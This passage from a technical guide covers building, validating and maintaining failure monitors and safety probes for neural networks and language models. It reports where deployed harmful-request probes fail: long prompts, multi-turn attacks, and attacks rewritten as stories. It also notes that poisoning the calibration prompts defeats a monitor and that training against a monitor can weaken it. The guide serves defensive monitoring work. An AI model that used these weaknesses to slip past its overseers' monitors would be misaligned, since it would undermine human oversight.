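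Two experiments used real images. For a network that sorted birds into nine groups, the most stable possible causes among 26 attributes were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays, the most stable possible causes were three findings that doctors associate with the disease. Nobody knows the true causes in these cases, and Sani and colleagues say they have no expertise in birds or lungs. The X-ray analysis used only 239 images. The method also assumes faithfulness and excludes features that determine one another.

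To study failures, an engineer could run the same search with the failure label in place of the output. The list should then contain only features that come before the failure, because symptoms don't satisfy the constraint in step 3.

If the engineer can edit the input, a direct test is better. Sani and colleagues describe a study that ran a commercial skin cancer detection tool on the same photographs with and without violet highlighting. The highlighting changed how likely the tool was to call a lesion cancerous. Since the lesions were identical, the highlighting caused any failure that appeared only when it was present.

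### Boundaries for choosing an action

An alarm usually leads to an action, and the features that best predict failure may not show what the action will do. Yabe (2020), in *Causality and Robust Optimization*, gives the example of a shop that charges more for umbrellas when it rains. Rain also raises demand, so high prices go with high sales. If a selection algorithm drops rain, someone reading the remaining model could conclude that raising the price will sell more umbrellas. When the price follows the rain exactly, the two carry the same information, so even a correct boundary can omit rain. Similarly, if a car slows down whenever there is glare, someone reading a model that kept speed and dropped glare could conclude that slowing down causes failures.

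*Causal and Interventional Markov Boundaries* (Triantafillou, Jabbari and Cooper, 2021) defines boundaries for this purpose. In the paper, do(X) means an intervention that sets an action X regardless of what would normally determine it. The paper is about medical treatment, but the definitions apply to any action.

| Boundary | What it best predicts |
|---|---|
| Observational | the outcome when nobody interferes with how X comes about |
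| Interventional | the outcome after someone sets X, using experimental data |
| Causal | the outcome after someone sets X, as far as observational data can show it |

The interventional boundary is the ordinary boundary in a graph without the arrows into X. The causal boundary can leave out a useful feature, because adding that feature may make the effect impossible to calculate from observational data. There can be several causal boundaries or none, as when a hidden factor directly influences both the action and the outcome. For example, if pilots take over when they sense trouble that no instrument records, it's impossible to tell from the logs alone whether takeovers help.

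Triantafillou and colleagues consider only features available before the action, which rules out later symptoms. Under a faithfulness assumption, they prove that every causal boundary lies inside the observational one, so an algorithm can search only subsets of the observational boundary. Their method first estimates the observational boundary from plentiful ordinary data. It then uses a small experiment to calculate the probability that each subset is the interventional boundary, and whether ordinary and experimental data agree for that subset. It pools the data where they agree and otherwise uses only the experiment. To make a prediction, it averages over the subsets, weighted by their probabilities. In simulations, combining the two kinds of data improved both the choice of features and the estimated effects.

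An engineer could use this to decide how to respond to an alarm. It would require randomizing whether the fallback takes over in some cases, which is much easier to do in a simulator than in an aircraft.

### What setting an activation can establish

In the glare example, forcing the brightness reading down would not prevent failures, but no amount of passive data on brightness and failure alone could show this. An engineer can test for this directly in a neural network, because software can overwrite any activation and then run the rest of the network.

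Ablation sets an activation to zero or to its average. If the output changes, it depends on that activation under those conditions, and a common cause such as text length can't explain the result. If nothing changes, self-repair may have hidden the effect. Zero may also be a value that the activation never takes in normal use, so the network may fail only because its state is unnatural.

An interchange intervention uses a value from another real input instead. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, apply it to tasks such as deciding whether an item's price lies between two limits. A model could solve this by checking the upper and lower limits separately. Suppose the first input asks whether $5 lies between $3 and $8, and the second whether $9 lies between $2 and $7. If some part of the activations holds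 the result of the upper check, then copying that part from the second input into the first should change the answer from yes to no. The new activations are

$$r_{\text{new}}=(I-Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{first}}+Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{second}},$$

where Q picks out the directions that are supposed to hold the result. An algorithm adjusts Q until such swaps change the answers as predicted. The share of swaps that do so measures how well those directions play the proposed role, which is more specific evidence than a change after ablation.

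Huang and colleagues then tested whether such activations predict the model's mistakes. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, on five tasks and ten kinds of changed input, such as a different currency, a translation or added typos. Half of the test answers were wrong. The table gives average AUCs, calculated from their results, for the same kind of linear probe on different activations.

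| Activations the probe reads | Original inputs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the identified mechanism | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Inside the identified mechanism | 0.90 | 0.78 |

On the original inputs, probes on the last token were nearly as good as probes on the mechanism. The advantage of probing the mechanism appeared mainly when the inputs changed, as the argument for causes predicts. That advantage came entirely from three of the five tasks, and the two kinds of probe scored nearly the same on the other two.

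The strongest method needs no examples of wrong answers. It copies the relevant activations from a new input into several inputs the model is known to handle correctly, and measures how consistently the resulting answers match the predicted ones. A low score suggests the model hasn't used its normal mechanism. This method did best on eight of the ten kinds of changed input, and could suit failures too rare to train on. However, each check requires running the model several times, and someone must first work out how the model solves the task. On a broad set of exam questions, where researchers know only part of the mechanism, the method did not consistently beat the model's own confidence.

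An activation can strongly affect the output and still be a poor feature for a monitor. Huang and colleagues found activations in earlier layers that passed the interchange test but predicted mistakes poorly. They suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, if the price model always performs the upper check correctly and makes its mistakes later, the answer depends on that check, but the check carries no information about failure.

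## Validate the monitor and keep it valid

Validation starts by making sure that features which fit the data by luck can't inflate the test score.

### Select features inside each training fold

In cross-validation, each part of the data, or fold, serves once as the test set. A common mistake is to choose the features using all the data and cross-validate only the classifier, so that the choice of features already depends on the test cases.

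Suppose there are 50 failures, 50 normal cases and 5,000 candidate features, all pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The engineer keeps the ten features whose averages differ most between the classes and adds them up, with a minus sign where failures have the lower average. The difference between two averages of 50 noise values has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the ten largest of 5,000 such differences are about 0.67 each. The sum therefore separates the classes by 6.7, with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, within each class. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, cross-validation gives an AUC of about

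$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{6.7}{3.2\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.93.$$

Choosing the features separately within each training set would show that the real AUC is 0.5. Adding another 4,900 normal cases would lower the inflated score only to 0.86, because the averages over the 50 failures would be just as noisy.

Every step that uses the labels should happen inside each cross-validation fold, including choosing the bins, the number of features and the alarm threshold. Near-duplicates must not end up on both sides of a split. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, removed exact copies and kept prompts built from the same template together. For a robot or a coding agent, all the steps of one run should stay on the same side of the split.

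Choosing the version that scores best on the test data is a milder form of the same mistake. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each probe design from 100 random starts and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. The start that did best on the test data often scored much better there than the one they kept, so reporting it would have overstated how well the design works.

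### Repeat the selection on resampled data

The selected features often differ from fold to fold. To see how much the choice depends on the sample, an engineer can rerun the whole selection on, say, 100 random halves of the data and count how often it picks each feature.

The engineer needs to group interchangeable features before counting how often each is selected. If brightness always equals glare and the algorithm breaks ties at random, it picks each in about 50 of 100 runs. Both look unreliable, yet every run includes one of them, so the table should list "glare or brightness: 100". Latents from neighbouring layers may be near-copies, so the engineer can test them for information equivalence before grouping them. If a feature appears in half the runs and has no substitute, it is unclear whether it belongs in the monitor, and usually only more recorded failures will settle that.

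A feature selection can be stable across resamples and still be wrong. In the glare example, a filter that ranks features one at a time would leave out the sensor fault in nearly every resample.

### Measure the accuracy given up

The small monitor needs a baseline that can use all the available information, such as a dense probe, trained and tested on the same splits. The two should be compared at the same false-alarm rate, or the result will mostly reflect where their thresholds were set.

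Suppose the dense monitor and the small one each flag 2% of normal cases, and the dense monitor catches 95 of 100 test failures while the small one catches 90. That five-point gap could be chance. If the dense monitor alone catches eight failures and the small one alone catches three, two equally good monitors would produce a split at least that uneven 23% of the time. Reading the eight failures that the small monitor missed and the dense one caught may be more useful than comparing the percentages. If they share a condition that no selected feature detects, as with the skid marks on TaxiNet's runway, the engineer knows what to add.

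Some loss is normal with language-model activations. The 20-latent probes described earlier made about 50% more errors than dense ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that even among Anthropic's dense probes for detecting harmful exchanges, the one that read every layer outperformed those that read fewer.

### Work out how many alarms will be right

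*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) distinguishes between what a probe can detect and whether a fixed alarm rule meets an operator's requirements. Much of the difference comes from how rare failures are. If π is the failure rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose 1% of cases are failures, and a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Among 10,000 cases, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 failures. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 normal cases, so 95 of its 293 alarms are right, a precision of about 32%. On a balanced test set, the same monitor would have a precision of 98%. If only one case in 1,000 is a failure, precision drops to 4.5%. To make half the alarms right at a failure rate of 1%, the engineer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to just under 1% while keeping recall at 95%.

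This is why developers of deployed probes care so much about false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Developers can also let a monitor that uses little compute raise many alarms and have a slower, better one check them. Cunningham and colleagues ran such a system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Roughly 99 in 100 escalations therefore ended without a flag, which would be intolerable if each one interrupted a user. These figures don't give the precision, which depends on how many of the flagged queries were harmful.

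### Work out how many failures the test needs

If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n independent failures is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on m of roughly 3/n. A monitor that catches all 300 failures in a test therefore has a miss rate of at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. One miss in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting 300 failures takes about 30,000 cases. The failures also have to be independent, and 300 frames from five bad landings are closer to five independent failures than to 300.

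The bound holds only for the kinds of case in the test, in the proportions in which they occur there. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, make this explicit by writing a network's error rate as

$$\sum_x \mathbf{1}\{N(x)\neq f(x)\}\,O_p(x),$$

where N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) the right answer, and $O_p(x)$ the operational profile, the probability of meeting input x in use. The same sum applies to a monitor's errors. Suppose someone tests the glare-only monitor on 300 failures recorded on sunny afternoons, all with glare. It catches every one, and the bound is 1%. In the original conditions a third of failures happen without glare, and it misses them all.

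### Test on failures that were absent from training

A partial remedy is to sort the recorded failures by kind, leave one kind out of training and selection, test on it, and repeat for each kind. An average over the kinds isn't enough, because a monitor that does well on one kind can be useless on another.

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool for making this comparison. The tool includes 19 published monitors designed to detect unfamiliar inputs to a neural network, creates distorted test images, and reports each monitor's results by type of input. It can also tune a monitor for a stated goal, such as detecting as many blurry images as possible while accepting at least 70% of familiar images. The table gives AUCs for three of the monitors on a network that classifies handwritten digits.

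| Unfamiliar input | GradNorm | MDS | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Higher contrast | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Inverted colours | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Rotation | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Japanese characters | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

GradNorm was the best monitor on noise, so an engineer who tested only on noise would have chosen it. On inverted images, however, its AUC was zero, meaning that it scored essentially every familiar digit as more unusual than every inverted one. These results come from a single small network, so the ranking may not hold for others.

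The test also needs inputs from outside the intended domain. Inputs from inside it show how often a monitor rejects familiar inputs, but a monitor that never raises an alarm would get a perfect score on them. One outside data set is too few. Cheng and colleagues used only pictures of clothing to represent everything that isn't a digit, and they call their own demonstration a counterexample to principled data collection.

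Some unexpected failures will turn up only in use. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that looks for past inputs similar to the current one that led to a very different output. It needs no labels and gives a person the conflicting cases to examine. At least one of the two outputs is often wrong, so these cases can supply new failures for testing the monitor. Clemont can't detect an error that the system makes consistently.

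### Error rates of probes built for deployment

Kramár and colleagues built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that now run with Gemini. They trained the probes on short prompts and some multi-turn conversations, but no long prompts. The long test prompts included whole codebases, and those for ordinary traffic averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

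| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Selected probe, best ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
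| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The linear probe detects short attacks fairly well but misses almost all long ones, because a harmful request hardly changes its average over a huge codebase. Using only the highest-scoring tokens catches every long attack but flags 44% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe averages over short windows and takes the highest average, which solves most of the problem without long training examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

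The selected probe still had difficulty with other changes. It missed 42% of short attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. These rates come from test sets that the developers assembled, partly from synthetic prompts, so rates on real attacks may differ.

None of these probes uses only a few features. Kramár and colleagues' probes use all the activations in a layer, and Anthropic's uses every layer. Goodfire's detector for Rakuten uses latents, but it uses all 32,768 of them. The results are good evidence about how probes fail when inputs change, but they tell us very little about whether a few readable features would be adequate for the same job.

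### Ask people to predict the alarms

A monitor with few features or rules isn't necessarily easy to understand. A direct test is to give people the rules and the feature values for new cases and ask whether the monitor will raise an alarm. Half the cases should be alarms, because if only 2% were, someone could score 98% by always answering no. With 20 such cases, a person who guesses at random gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

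The cases should include some that the monitor gets wrong. Otherwise people can answer from their own sense of when the system fails, without understanding the monitor. In the glare example, a frame with disagreement, glare and a sensor fault has a linear score of 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, just enough for an alarm, though a reader might expect the fault to prevent it. A follow-up question is which single change would have prevented the alarm.

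A control group that sees the same cases without the rule shows how much the rule helps. A rule is easy to apply when someone has already worked out the feature values, so for latents the testers should also ask people to predict from the label alone whether the latent will be active on a new text. Reviewers need more context for this prediction than the short snippets in Kerrigan and colleagues' pilot.

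The most practical test is whether reviewers can find faults in the monitor. The engineer can plant a fault, such as a feature recorded after the failure, and count how many reviewers notice it in the small monitor and in the dense one. If the small monitor is less accurate because it was designed to be easy to inspect, the difference between the counts measures the benefit gained in return.

### Run the monitor without acting on it

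In a shadow phase, the monitor runs on live cases and logs its alarms but does not stop any case, so people can see how each flagged case ends.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a language-model agent's monitor that includes a rule for detecting repeated boilerplate, a sign of made-up content. On its first day in shadow mode, the rule flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeat legitimately. The developers could see why and fixed the rule the same day by requiring a minimum amount of descriptive text. Earlier tests had found no false alarms, but they covered only four cases, which puts the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 53%. The next 26 days in shadow mode passed without an alarm. This is some evidence that false alarms are rare, but it is not evidence about recall unless someone knows that failures occurred in that period.

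### Reset the threshold after an update

Duan trained dense probes on two open language models, froze the probes and then changed the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal data were affected most. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so most of the information was still there, but the old probes' weights no longer matched it. A monitor that reads a few fixed neurons or latents could well have the same problem.

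The alarm rate can change a lot even when AUC barely changes. If an update adds the same amount to every score, their order and the AUC stay the same, but more normal cases cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the language model with an updated version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUC changed by more than 0.0058. If scores are normally distributed, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations is enough to cause that increase. If 1% of cases are failures and recall is 95%, the same increase would lower precision from 49% to 6%.

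The check takes little work and needs no new labels. The engineer keeps a set of harmless prompts, runs them through the updated model and checks the monitor's new scores. Counting alarms gives an imprecise estimate of the false-alarm rate, because at a true rate of 1%, 1,000 prompts should produce about ten alarms, but anything from 4 to 17 would be unremarkable. Shire and Kim instead estimated the rate from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. In their first set of updates, this method flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUC flagged 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

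Using the stored prompts to choose a new threshold restored the false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons in that first set. It doesn't restore lost recall, so recall needs a separate test on known failures. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts, the monitor caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts at the new threshold.

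Duan repairs the monitor differently, by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learning to translate the new activations into the old ones. This method repaired all 111 cases that needed it in one set of experiments, but a case counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that such translations preserved AUC but often left the false-alarm rate well off target, so an engineer who uses one should reset the threshold afterwards.

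### Select the features again after retraining

A new threshold can't help if the chosen features no longer carry the information the monitor needs. Labels from known failures may also be wrong for the new system. A prompt that asks for help with a cyberattack is still harmful after the model changes, so its label still applies. But if a label records that the old system answered wrongly, the new system may answer that input correctly and fail on others that used to be safe. The engineer then has to run the new system and label its results before testing recall or selecting features.

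If the old features still perform about as well as a fresh selection, keeping them avoids relearning the monitor. If they perform worse, the procedure starts again, including the checks on labels and stability. Training a system against its monitor can weaken the chosen features, so a fall in alarms after such training isn't by itself evidence of fewer failures.

Some probes may need less rebuilding. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that summarise all of a model's layers in a form that other models share. When moved to a different model without new labels, they kept on average at least 85% of the above-chance AUC of a probe trained on that model. If the trained probe would reach 0.90, that means about 0.84. The transfer sometimes failed even when the new model clearly contained the information, so each transfer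 still needs testing.

### Keep checking between updates

The system can also change without retraining. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested 768 probes under different batch sizes and numerical precisions, which slightly alter activations. The probes were stable overall, but changes in total accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. If 30 wrong verdicts become right and 30 right ones become wrong, accuracy stays the same, so detecting these changes requires comparing the verdicts one by one.

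A daily drift test with a 5% chance of a false warning will almost certainly give one within 100 days. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting scheme that limits the chance of a false warning over an entire run, however long. The scheme tests models of an agent's environment, but a simple version also works for testing a monitor's false-alarm rate.

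Suppose the false alarm rate on normal cases should be at most 1%. The check starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by 5 after each false alarm and by 0.959 after each normal case without one, and gives a warning if the value reaches 20. At a rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.959, just under 1, so the value does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the rate has risen to 5%, a warning comes after roughly 90 normal cases on average.

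This requires someone to establish which cases were normal. A rise in total alarms could mean that the monitor has drifted or that the system is failing more often. Checking a sample of alarms distinguishes the two, but finding missed failures takes far more work. In the earlier example with a failure rate of 1% and a recall of 95%, about one unflagged case in 1,900 is a missed failure. Reviewers can find more missed failures by concentrating on cases just below the threshold, but they also need to check some cases at random, because a failure that doesn't show up in any of the chosen features may have a very low score.
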